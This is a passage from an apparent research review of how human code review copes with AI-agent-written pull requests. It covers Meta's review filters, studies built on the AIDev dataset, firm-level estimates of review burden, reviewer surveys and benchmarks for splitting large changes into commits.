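Meta's real filter also uses the drift estimate and limits which changes are eligible. During the filter's rollout in spring 2026, Meta attributed no defects to changes that authors had reviewed themselves. But developers later reverted 0.33% of those changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones. One revert among 300 changes would give a rate of 0.33%, so the difference may be chance. The absence of known defects is also weak reassurance unless we know how many changes there were and how long anyone waited for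 problems to appear.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, another filter, which combines risk scores, AI review and automated checks. Median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed, but RADAR accepts only low-risk changes, which people would probably also have reviewed faster than other changes. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close.

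#### Checking what people stop reading

People may not use the time AI review frees to read the remaining changes more carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company, automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Each reviewer was also handling about twice as many pull requests, so reliance on the AI, overload or both could explain the increase. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), people who used AI review found it no easier to keep up.

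A filter's mistakes are easier to measure than a guide's. A team can have people review a random sample of the changes the filter let through, without telling them which ones those are, and count the defects they find. With a guide, every change is recorded as reviewed, even if the reviewer looked only at the highlights. To measure what the guide causes reviewers to miss, the team would have to compare how many defects they find outside the highlighted lines with and without it. Until someone does that, it's safer to reveal the highlights after the first reading.

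AI review can also go to the author, or to the agent that wrote the change, before anyone else sees it. WirelessCar's developers wanted this, and Meta's second trial suggests that authors can use AI fixes without slowing reviewers down. Authors at Meta who saw the drift estimate reduced drift by about six points more on a 100-point scale than those who didn't, but they had chosen to use the new interface and may already have been more careful. Giving the author or agent the AI review first avoids anchoring the reviewer, but they must still test any fixes, because the coding agents studied by Patel and colleagues sometimes broke working code when they reviewed their own changes.

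## Agent-written changes in public repositories and inside firms

AI agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That was more than 40% of all pull requests opened on the site that month, up from 17% in March.

Researchers who study agent-written changes in public repositories can read each change and its comments, but they usually have to guess whether an agent wrote it. Those who study firms can find out when a company adopted agents, but they mostly see averages over all its pull requests, whether agents or people wrote them. Review seems to have become faster in the public data and slower in the firms.

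### How researchers identify agent-written pull requests

Many of the public studies use the AIDev dataset. The copy that Ogenrwot and Businge downloaded in November 2025 contained 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 repositories, but only 6,618 human-written ones for comparison.

GitHub doesn't record who typed a line of code, so researchers look for marks that agents leave behind. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used AIDev's labels and, where there were none, checked for three kinds of mark:

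- the account that opened the pull request, such as Copilot's or Devin's
- the name of the branch (the separate copy of the code that holds the change), which may start with `codex/` or `cursor/`
- text in the description, such as the signature "Generated with Claude Code"

A developer who deletes the signature and renames the branch leaves none of these marks. The change is then missing from the agent sample and may enter the human one, which in Farrag's study consists of pull requests without detected marks. Suppose 40% of agent-written pull requests and 10% of human ones serve several purposes, but a fifth of the "human" sample is unmarked agent work. Then 16% of the human sample would serve several purposes, and the measured gap would be 24 percentage points instead of 30. This problem gets worse as more people use agents.

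The marks also don't show how much a person contributed, so the same mark can appear on a change an agent made alone and on one where a maintainer directed every edit. Pull requests from Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor come from the developer's own account, and in Farrag's data these pull requests received 53% of the comments on agent-written changes.

AIDev also leaves out private code, and its most detailed part covers only repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Its results may not apply to a company's internal software or a small project with one maintainer.

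### Several purposes in one pull request

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code with 567 human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects. This keeps differences in skill and project rules from distorting the comparison. The agent-written changes date from February to April 2025, Claude Code's first weeks, but the researchers went back as far as April 2024 to find enough matching human-written ones.

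In a sample of merged pull requests labelled by purpose, 85 of the 213 written by agents (39.9%) had several purposes, compared with 27 of the 221 written by humans (12.2%).

Not all of these were tangled changes. "Test" was one of the labels, so a pull request that added a feature and its tests counted as having two purposes, although reviewers normally want to see these together. Only 40 of the agent-written pull requests had the test label, so at least 45 (21%) combined other purposes. That is still well above the 12.2% for human changes, which includes any combinations with tests. Some of the 45 may have combined code with its documentation, which also belongs together, so the share of tangled changes could be lower.

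#### Rejections and revisions

Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent-written pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Watanabe and colleagues list size among the top three reasons for rejecting agent-written changes, but only three of the 92 rejections were for size. Another 11 were rejected in favor of a different solution, five existed only to trigger automated checks, and three had become obsolete. Nobody gave a reason for 59 of the 92.

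A maintainer closed one of the three oversized changes with a request for "smaller, more focused PRs", so some maintainers object to size. The data can't show how many, because size may also explain some of the rejections given without a reason, and the rejections don't include huge changes that maintainers skimmed and merged.

Of the merged pull requests, 45.1% of the agent-written ones and 41.5% of the human ones had revisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 214 revised agent-written changes, 48% had bug fixes, 29% documentation updates, 27% refactoring and 23% style corrections, such as removing unused imports. Watanabe and colleagues recommend putting a project's style rules and design principles in a file that the agent reads. This takes little effort and should save reviewers some routine comments. However, the researchers didn't classify revisions to the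 human changes, so they can't say whether agents need more style corrections than people do.

Their definition of a revision is also too broad. They counted every commit after the first, so a developer who split a change into three tidy commits before asking for review would seem to have revised it twice. Some revisions added new features. The 45.1% therefore isn't the share of changes that reviewers sent back.

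### Commits, files and lines

In January 2026, Ogenrwot and Businge compared the structure of 24,014 merged agent-written pull requests in AIDev with that of 5,081 merged human ones. They measured each difference with *Cliff's delta*, which is the probability that a randomly drawn human pull request is larger than a randomly drawn agent-written one, minus the probability that it is smaller. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to be larger. The last column below converts delta into a share of pairs, counting ties as half.

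| Measure | Cliff's delta | Pairs in which the human change is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.54 | 77% |
| Files touched | 0.45 | 72% |
| Lines deleted | 0.45 | 72% |
| Lines added | 0.28 | 64% |
| All lines changed | 0.32 | 66% |

By the usual convention, the difference in commits is large and the difference in changed lines is small. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents differ from people mainly in how they distribute a change over commits and files. But even with a difference classed as small, the human change has more lines in about two out of three pairs.

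According to the paper's text, human pull requests often involve more commits than agent-written ones, but its totals work out to an average of 18 commits per agent-written pull request and 4.6 per human one. A few agent-written pull requests with very many commits could raise the average that far, or the total may count something other than distinct commits. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the data don't show that agents put too much into each commit.

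The two studies also seem to differ on the size of changes. In the sample from Watanabe and colleagues, the median agent-written change added 48 lines and the median human-written change added 24, and both touched two files. The choice of agent probably explains much of the difference between the studies, since Watanabe and colleagues studied only Claude Code, while AIDev mixes five agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the median size of the other groups'.

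The odds that developers later reverted a change also varied between agents. Compared with the same baseline, they were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. Claude Code's larger changes waited longer for a first review and more often contained "smells", code patterns that tend to signal a problem. This may reflect their size rather than the quality of each line. People may also give Claude Code bigger tasks, so the figures don't show how large its changes would be for the same work.

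### Comments about code outside the diff

Reviewers sometimes object to a change because of code elsewhere in the repository. In one of Farrag's examples, an agent changed a file in a note-taking project called em, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't changed.

Farrag measured how often reviewers mention code outside the change, using 92,042 human comments on agent-written pull requests from 2,034 repositories. A program picked out the names of files, functions and other items in each comment, then looked them up in the repository as it stood before the change. In 6.5% of the comments, at least one name matched something that existed outside the change. When the program looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched, so coincidence explains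 little of the result.

The true share is probably higher. In a check of 600 comments, about 82% of the program's matches on agent-written changes were correct, but it found only 59% of the real references. These error rates imply a share of around 9%, though the 59% figure is based on few cases. The program would miss a comment such as "we already have something for this" because the comment doesn't name anything.

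Comments referred to outside code more often in larger repositories, which have more existing code to point to. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files raised the odds of such a reference by 35%, with most of the rise between small and mid-sized repositories. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between agent and human pull requests. These comments therefore don't show that agents know less about a codebase than human authors do.

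Many of the comments did identify work missing from the change. Across agent-written and human changes, 10.9% of the files outside the change that reviewers named were in the pull request by the end, and the rate for other files from the same directories was less than a tenth of that. The reviewer may have prompted the addition, or may have mentioned a file that the author was going to edit anyway.

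A shorter or better-ordered diff wouldn't help a reviewer notice an existing function that the agent should have used. The agent could search for one before submitting, and the description of the change could name the unchanged code that the new code relies on. In the to-do list change, that would include the code that sets `event.start`. Nobody has tested whether naming this code helps reviewers find defects.

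#### Extra rounds of review

Zhong and colleagues also counted rounds of discussion in their 278,790 review conversations. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds over AI-written code than over human-written code.

That is a modest burden for each conversation, and it has several possible causes. The code may be worse, or the reviewer may have to ask about decisions that a colleague would have explained in person. Reviewers may also be more willing to ask for another round when an agent will do the work. We can't tell from the difference alone which of these matters most.

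### Faster reviews in open source

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, reports that pull requests from Codex closed about ten times faster than human ones, but questions how much scrutiny the Codex pull requests received.

Agents may not be the reason reviews are getting faster. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compares the work of 669 developers in 103 AIDev repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Changes that seemed specific to working with agents included 77% longer descriptions and small improvements in testing.

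This weakens the claim that agents make individual developers careless. It doesn't rule out a broader effect of AI, because developers in the comparison repositories may have used agents that left no marks, or AI tools to help with review. If they did, the comparison would miss part of the effect it was meant to measure.

### Firms before and after they adopt agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies companies that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking the work of engineering teams. Jellyfish's records combine GitHub activity, calendars, AI tool use, and tasks from Jira, a task management program. The latest version, dated 14 November 2026, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. An earlier version, dated 4 August and widely reported in October, covers 718 firms but stops in March 2026.

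#### How adoption dates identify an effect

Chen and Stratton use differences in when firms adopted agents. Comparing firms that use agents with firms that don't would be misleading, because the adopters may already have been growing faster.

Suppose firm A adopts agents in March and firm B in October. Between February and September, pull requests per engineer rise from 10 to 14 a month at A and from 10 to 11 at B. Without agents, A would probably have had the same increase as B, so the estimated effect is three extra pull requests a month, or 30% of A's starting level. The researchers combine many such comparisons, a method called *staggered difference-in-differences*.

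The comparison works only if A and B would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small trials delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just before a big project.

The estimates also describe the effect of a firm adopting agents, not the effect of an agent writing a particular change. They include engineers who never used the agents, and the effects of any rules the firm introduced in response to adoption.

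#### What changed

Woodruff (2026) summarises the November results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The August figures below come from the paper and from an AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
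| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Jira tasks finished | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

In the November figure, review time runs from submission to approval, and it rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. If the total consisted only of those two parts, its increase would be between 58.5% and 59.9%. The total probably includes another stage that grew less, or the estimates come from slightly different sets of pull requests.

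A firm with 35.7% more pull requests and 38.6% more comments on each would have about 88% more review comments in total (1.357 × 1.386 = 1.88). Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell 22.7%.

Firms can't easily add reviewers from elsewhere. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code and so could supply the kind of context that Farrag's reviewers pointed to. A new hire can't do that at first.

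#### How much more work gets finished

The August version of the study supported the conclusion that agents produce more code but little more finished software. Its estimates ruled out an increase in finished output of more than 12%, but the central estimate in the November version was 13.7%. The later version covers different firms and five more months, with newer agents, so both results can be right for their own samples. But it is no longer accurate to cite the study as showing that finished work didn't rise.

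Even so, the number of finished tasks rose less than a third as much as lines of code. Tasks might have become larger, which would hide some of the gain. The August version checked this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

Other data suggest a similar loss between writing code and delivering it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI increased coding activity much more than software releases. It estimates an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI, the ratio of AI to human effort would rise by only roughly 2.5%. People still have to do some of the work, which limits how much AI-written code can increase releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately,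 but total usage did not rise.

Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341.4%. These numbers depend on the model, but they show why managers may push for faster reviews. Woodruff points out that approval time falls both when changes become easier to understand and when people stop reading them, so a firm that tracks only speed can't tell which has happened.

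### More change requests without larger pull requests

Two results from the August version suggest that size is not the main problem. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes rose by 12 percentage points, from a baseline of 13%, but the size of pull requests didn't change significantly. The volume figures are consistent with this, since 30% more lines in 23% more pull requests would make the average pull request only about 6% larger. The November figures for lines and pull requests also imply an increase of about 6%.

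More pull requests can explain why each one waits longer, but not why reviewers ask for changes to a larger share of them. Larger pull requests could explain that increase, but their average size didn't grow much. Pipeline Mag therefore concludes that agents' drafts need more repair, and that adding reviewers addresses the wrong problem. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can also lower the quality of drafts while making them faster to write.

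Worse drafts are probably part of the explanation, but stricter reviewing could produce the same numbers. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-generated commits caused outages, the company required senior engineers to approve AI-generated code. At a firm like that, change requests could rise even if the code was no worse than before.

Bug reports offer a partial check on whether reviewers are missing more bad changes. Suppose that before adoption, reviewers requested changes to 13 of every 100 pull requests and missed another 13 that needed them. If drafts got worse and reviewers still caught half of the bad ones, they would now request changes to 25 and miss 25. With 23% more pull requests, the number missed would rise from 13 to about 31. But bug reports per developer showed no significant change in the November version, which suggests that reviewers are catching a larger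 share of serious problems, whether or not drafts are worse. The inference is weak because many requests concern maintainability problems, which wouldn't lead to bug reports, and Jira tickets are a poor guide to outages.

The rise in comments may come mostly from AI tools, which wrote 23.3% of review comments at these firms by March 2026. A 35% rise turns 100 comments into 135. If AI tools wrote 23.3% of those 135, people wrote about 104, hardly more than before. This calculation assumes that the study's count includes AI comments and that firms had few of them before adopting agents. If both are true, the 35% rise is weak evidence of how much repair human reviewers think the drafts need. AI tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so they are less likely to explain the rise in change requests.

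Even if quality is the main problem, the form of a change still matters. Reviewers could reasonably send back a 100-line pull request because it mixes three purposes or duplicates an existing function instead of calling it, even though it is no larger than one without these problems. The study rules out a large increase in average size as the main reason, but not worse splitting of changes, more edits the task didn't need, or less helpful explanations.

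#### Reports that pull requests are growing

An industry survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe also suggests that pull requests are getting bigger (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about review, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the results. Half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%, which fits Chen and Stratton's estimates well.

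Both accounts of size could be true, because people may notice large changes more than averages. Suppose a team gets 100 pull requests a month, ten of them over 1,000 lines. If the number of pull requests rises 35.7% and the mix of sizes stays the same, the team will get about 14 large ones a month. Its reviewers would be right that they see more large changes, even though the average size hasn't changed.

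A firm that mostly uses Claude Code may also see much larger pull requests than one that uses Copilot, and an average over hundreds of firms would hide the difference. Chen and Stratton's average includes human changes too. If 40% of a firm's pull requests come from agents and those are 50% larger than the rest, the overall average rises by only 20%, and by less if people start submitting smaller changes.

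AI review tools may be making some changes smaller. Jellyfish reports that when it turned on an AI reviewer for 18 of its own engineers, their number of pull requests more than doubled but they didn't write more code, so their average pull request must have shrunk by more than half. This is a small trial by a company that sells productivity tracking, and it doesn't show that reviewers caught more defects. But 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's November data had adopted AI review tools. If those tools encourage people to submit work in smaller pieces, they could offset larger changes from agents and keep the average size of a change flat.

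Jellyfish's records could help settle the disagreement if researchers separated agent-written pull requests from human ones within the same firm and reported the full range of sizes. They could then compare how often reviewers request changes to agent-written and human pull requests of similar size and purpose. Any remaining difference would suggest that the drafts differ in quality or that firms apply stricter rules to AI-written code. Knowing when firms introduced those rules would help distinguish between the two explanations.

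## What reviewers say in surveys and interviews

Company records show that review takes longer after a firm adopts agents, but they don't show what reviewers find hard about it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026), Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill studied those difficulties by interviewing 24 developers at a large multinational software company where AI tools are widely available, then surveying 2,590 others in July and August 2026.

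Surveys are better at measuring how burdened reviewers feel than how many defects they miss, because reviewers usually don't know about those defects. Reviewers also misjudge what affects their reviewing. In the file-position experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, for example, most participants denied that position had made a difference.

### Large changes that authors can't explain

Of the respondents, 62% said it was difficult to keep up with reviews, and 18% disagreed. Those who had worked as developers before AI coding tools also compared the periods before and after the tools arrived. Each row below is based on about 300 answers, and the remaining respondents saw no change.

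| Compared with before authors used AI | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change when asked | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The reviewer spent extra time working out a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
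| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked context the reviewer needed | 20% | 47% |

The last row shows an improvement, which seems to conflict with the complaints about poor explanations. The likely reason is that agents nearly always write a description, but the person who submits the change may not have read the code and so can't answer questions about it. One interviewee asked an author about a decision and learned that the AI had made it and the author hadn't changed it. If authors can't answer such questions, the agent has to answer more of them in its description.

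The improvement also makes the complaints more believable, since people who simply disliked AI-written code would probably have said that everything had got worse. Of the respondents, 31% said that authors now leave their comments unaddressed less often than before, and 24% said more often. Several interviewees described the opposite of an improvement, but the researchers had recruited most of the interviewees because they reviewed unusually many changes, so their experience may be worse than a typical reviewer's.

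Only 9% of the people the researchers emailed answered the survey. Developers who were struggling may have been more eager to reply, or too busy to, so the 62% is an uncertain estimate for the whole company.

The AI review vendor CodeRabbit sponsored the LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Kerner reports that 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The answers about pull request size are close to those in the survey by Newman and colleagues, though both surveys record impressions rather than measurements.

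### From individual lines to design and intent

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

Interviewees gave two explanations for the shift. Some trusted AI tools to catch small mistakes, which freed them to think about design. Others had too much code to read closely and had to choose what to look at. The survey answers don't show how much each reason contributed.

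The difference matters for a bug like the swapped positions in the to-do list change. A reviewer who checks only that users want drag-and-drop and that the code is in a sensible place will miss it. That's acceptable if an AI reviewer reliably catches such bugs, but 54% of respondents said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. After relying on AI review, 46% worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves.

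Reviewers may also lack the information they need to judge design. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects a system's architecture. At the software company, 44% said authors discuss design with them in advance less than they used to, and 20% disagreed. So a pull request may be the first place a reviewer sees the design. One engineering manager asks the team to submit code with a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it. An agent could submit such a plan too, though a plan written after the code might only justify what the agent had already done.

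### Why AI review hasn't made it easier to keep up

Most respondents at the software company (82%) had used AI to review code. Newman and colleagues found no evidence that respondents had less difficulty keeping up if they used AI review, used it more often or saw more AI comments. Those who had used AI review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (r = 0.16).

Yet 78% of respondents said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews (4% said the opposite), and 68% said it had made them faster (11% said slower).

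Both results can be true if the busiest reviewers are the most likely to use AI. Suppose AI cuts the time per review from 30 minutes to 20. Someone with 18 reviews a day would save three hours but still spend six reviewing and struggle to keep up. A colleague with four reviews a day would need only two hours without AI. In a survey, the AI user would seem worse off despite the time saved. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

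The survey therefore shows only that using AI review hasn't been enough to solve the problem, not that AI review is useless. The reported gains are uncertain too, since GPT-4's reviews didn't clearly improve speed or effectiveness in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. A better test would track the same reviewers' workload and missed defects before and after they start using AI.

### Which changes need more explanation

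*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept each of eight types of change without asking for more explanation, assuming the automated tests passed. They rated each type once for changes written by people and once for changes written by AI.

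The first two columns of figures give the share of people who answered "likely" or "very likely". The other columns compare each person's two ratings on the full five-point scale. Most of the counts in those columns were calculated from published percentages.

| Type of change | Would accept from a person | Would accept from AI | Rated AI lower | Same | Rated AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
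| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% | 96 | 119 | 24 |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% | 120 | 86 | 33 |
| Added tests | 79% | 62% | 81 | 119 | 39 |
| Refactoring | 52% | 20% | 146 | 72 | 21 |
| Performance | 23% | 12% | 129 | 87 | 23 |
| Concurrency (code that runs in parallel) | 12% | 11% | 117 | 107 | 15 |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% | 95 | 126 | 18 |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% | 41 | 187 | 11 |

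Respondents were less willing to accept the AI version in all eight cases. The difference was greatest for refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. Of the 167 people who rated the two versions differently, 146 (87%) gave the AI version the lower rating.

A likely reason is that reviewers can't easily verify a claim that behaviour hasn't changed. Passing tests support the claim only for the behaviour they cover. Reviewers may trust a colleague to have thought about the rest, but they don't know whether an agent has. An agent could help by stating which behaviour must stay the same and how it checked, for instance by running the old and new code on the same inputs.

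The paired counts show only where people want more explanation from an AI than from a human, so they don't rank changes by how much explanation they need overall. For security-sensitive code, 187 people rated the AI and human versions the same, mainly because few would accept such a change from anyone without more explanation. An agent should therefore explain security changes at least as thoroughly as refactoring, even though AI and human ratings differ much less for security changes.

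The explanation also has to suit the change. Of 171 usable suggestions for new team rules, a third would require evidence matched to the change's risks. A database change might need a plan for undoing it, while a claim about speed needs a benchmark.

The researchers treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation. The experiment by Singh and colleagues also casts doubt on whether the gaps would be as large in practice. They found that an AI label had no clear effect on acceptance, although they didn't ask about the need for explanation.

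The differences between types of change are probably more reliable than the size of each gap, because the question order and wording were the same for all eight types. The order and wording could still have influenced answers about refactoring more, where opinions about human-written changes were already split.

### Grouping related files

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, recruited mainly through 182 open-source projects, about the order in which they read files. Of the 1,069 who rated alphabetical order, 109 (10.2%) considered it optimal, 54% considered it suboptimal and 36% were neutral.

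People annoyed by alphabetical order have more reason to answer a survey about it, so the 54% may be too high. But some people who follow that order are dissatisfied with it too. About 42% of respondents follow it, and of those who also rated it, only 9.9% called it optimal. Its defenders mostly valued being able to predict where a file would be, or said that order hardly matters in a small change.

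Critics of alphabetical file order said it separates code from its tests and makes reviewers jump between files. Some had written comments that became irrelevant when they reached a later file. About 41% rearrange the files in their heads or use other tools to help.

When asked what order they would prefer, respondents most often chose sorting files by how they depend on each other (489) or grouping them by module or purpose (452). People could name more than one order, and these two made up about two-thirds of all the orders named. No single order had majority support.

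Only 19 people wanted the author to choose the order, but this may be weak evidence about whether reviewers would welcome an agent's choice. Four answers received more than 400 mentions each and no other answer received more than 20, which suggests that those four were options on the form and respondents had to write in the rest.

The preference for grouping fits the theory of Baum and colleagues, who recommend keeping related parts together, but it doesn't show that grouping helps reviewers catch bugs. Rahman and colleagues report that 63.9% of respondents were concerned or uncertain about whether file order had affected their ability to find bugs, but only about 8% answered "yes", and the rest said "maybe". "Maybe" is a reasonable answer, because reviewers can't know which bugs a different order would have revealed. The records of later bug fixes are also inconclusive, with only a very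 weak link between file position and missed bugs.

### What reviewers want authors to do

At the software company, respondents chose the two most helpful strategies from a list that left out AI review tools.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on the author's intent or decisions | 36% | 26% |
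| Document unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward code review | 27% | 16% |
| Require changes to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

In a separate question about AI review tools, the top strategy was again a check before submission, with authors running an AI review on their own changes. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring this. It could remove simple mistakes, but the author may still be unable to explain the code. Authors learn something about a change by reading it, but may learn nothing if they tell an agent to fix every AI comment. The self-review option in the table covered both manual and AI checks, so its popularity doesn't show which kind reviewers found helpful.

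Survey answers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also support explaining intent and limiting size. When asked what would make them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, 65% of respondents chose a vague or generic AI-generated description, 51% chose a very large change that the author hadn't clearly broken down, and 51% chose missing tests for a change in behaviour. Respondents picked these reasons from a list and might not have named them unprompted, but they had raised similar concerns in open answers earlier in the survey.

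Size limits may rank low at the software company because few teams there have tried them. Assuming respondents chose only from strategies they had seen in use, about 61% of those who had seen size limits put them in their top two (11 of 18), close to the 66% for self-review (27 of 41). Reviewers who find large changes tiring have good reason to like a limit even if it doesn't help them find more defects. A limit's value also depends on how well agents can split their work.

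## Tests of methods that split a large change into commits

A team that blocks large pull requests needs a way to divide them. An agent can split a change after finishing it, or plan the parts before writing any code. Most tests so far concern splitting afterwards. They show that software can turn a large change into a series of commits that each leave the code loadable. They have not shown that people find more defects when they review the split version.

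### What a splitting method must produce

Call the code before the change V₀ and the code after it V*. The method sorts the edits into an ordered series of commits, c₁ to cₖ, that meets three conditions:

- Every edit belongs to exactly one commit, and every commit has at least one edit.
- The commits apply in order, and each produces a new version of the code: V₁, V₂ and so on.
- The last version, Vₖ, is identical to V*.

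The method only reorganises the change, so any bug in the original remains. A single commit containing everything also meets all three conditions, so a test has to assess how finely and sensibly a method splits the change.

*AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) collected 800 real changes with a median of 12 blocks of adjacent changed lines. Twelve blocks can be grouped into commits in about 4.2 million ways, even before anyone chooses an order for the commits.

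### From links in the code to purposes

Early methods grouped edits that were linked in the code. Barnett and colleagues (2015) put two edits together if one defined something that the other used, or if both used the same thing. Later methods represented the change as a graph of dependencies and looked for clusters in it. UTANGO (2022), for example, used a trained neural network to represent each edit together with the code around it, then clustered those representations.

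*ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with several of these on artificial tangled changes, each made by merging two or three commits from a C# project.

| Method | Basis for grouping | Changed statements placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Definitions and uses | 10.9% |
| Flexeme | Graph of dependencies and names | 33.0% |
| UTANGO | Graph and neural network | 45.4% |
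| HD-GNN | The same, plus hidden dependencies | 50.5% |
| Atomizer | Purpose inferred by a language model | 57.0% |

Links can mislead because edits that touch the same code may have different purposes. In one real commit, a programmer corrected a variable's type and also fixed a misspelled function call that assigned a value to it. A method that follows links would group the two fixes, although they have nothing else in common.

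Atomizer tries to work out why each edit was made. It gives one language model four roles:

1. The first reduces the diff to small groups of connected edits, with just enough unchanged code to make sense of them.
2. The second describes what each group changes, how that affects the program and why someone would want it. It then assigns a category, such as "bug fix" or "refactoring", and writes a one-line summary.
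3. The third combines groups that have the same category and similar summaries.
4. The fourth looks for the main purpose of each combined group and rejects edits that don't fit. The third role then moves those edits elsewhere, and the cycle runs for up to three rounds.

The final check seems useful, since accuracy fell from 57.0% to 51.2% without it. On the largest changes, Atomizer placed 57.6% of statements correctly, compared with 41.4% for HD-GNN.

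Still, 57% is not a high score. The C# comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, not splitting at all. If a change merges two commits, keeping it whole could put at least half of the statements in the right group. The categories also cause a problem for reviewers. Atomizer combines only edits in the same category, and "test" is separate from "feature", so a new feature and its tests would end up in different commits.

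### Why agreement with the original commits is a weak score

Artificial mixtures are easier to split than real changes. Lin and colleagues made their 800 changes by squashing two to eight consecutive commits by the same author, and scored splits with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the original commits and about 0 for chance agreement. One simple splitting method scored 0.33 higher on artificial mixtures than on the real changes. Commits from unrelated work tend to involve different files and names, whereas one person's work over a few days often returns to the same code. Atomizer scored 62% and 65% on two small sets of real commits labelled by experts, so its results don't come only from easy mixtures.

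The original commits are also just one reasonable way to divide the work. One developer might keep a small cleanup with the bug fix that prompted it, and another might separate them. The best agent that Lin and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, scored 0.46 against the developers' commits. It agreed more closely with the second-best agent, which ran GLM-5, scoring 0.59. The two models may group changes in similar ways that developers don't, or the developers' commits may be less natural groupings than they seem.

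A different measure suggests that low agreement needn't mean a bad split. For 151 of the changes, the researchers removed one commit at a time from the finished code and reran tests. In a good split, each test should fail for only one of the removed commits. This was true of 91.7% of the failures with GPT-5.4's commits and 92.2% with the developers' own.

The agents grouped unrelated edits because they were in the same file, and attached tests or helper code to the nearest edit instead of the one they supported. Two weaker agents scored 0.31 and 0.29, which is worse than making one commit per file (0.34). Some agents also left out edits or used them twice. The agent running GPT-5.4 assigned every edit exactly once in 798 of 800 cases, but the one running Kimi K2.5 did so in only 550. Any tool that relies on an agent to split a change therefore needs to check that the commits together make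 up the original change.

#### A split that breaks the program

A grouping score also doesn't measure what happens when a split goes wrong. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three edits. Edit A changes how much the program logs. Edits B and C switch its data storage backend from `local` to `sqlite`. B replaces `local` with `sqlite` in the list of available backends, and C makes `sqlite` the default. When the program starts, it looks up the default in the list.

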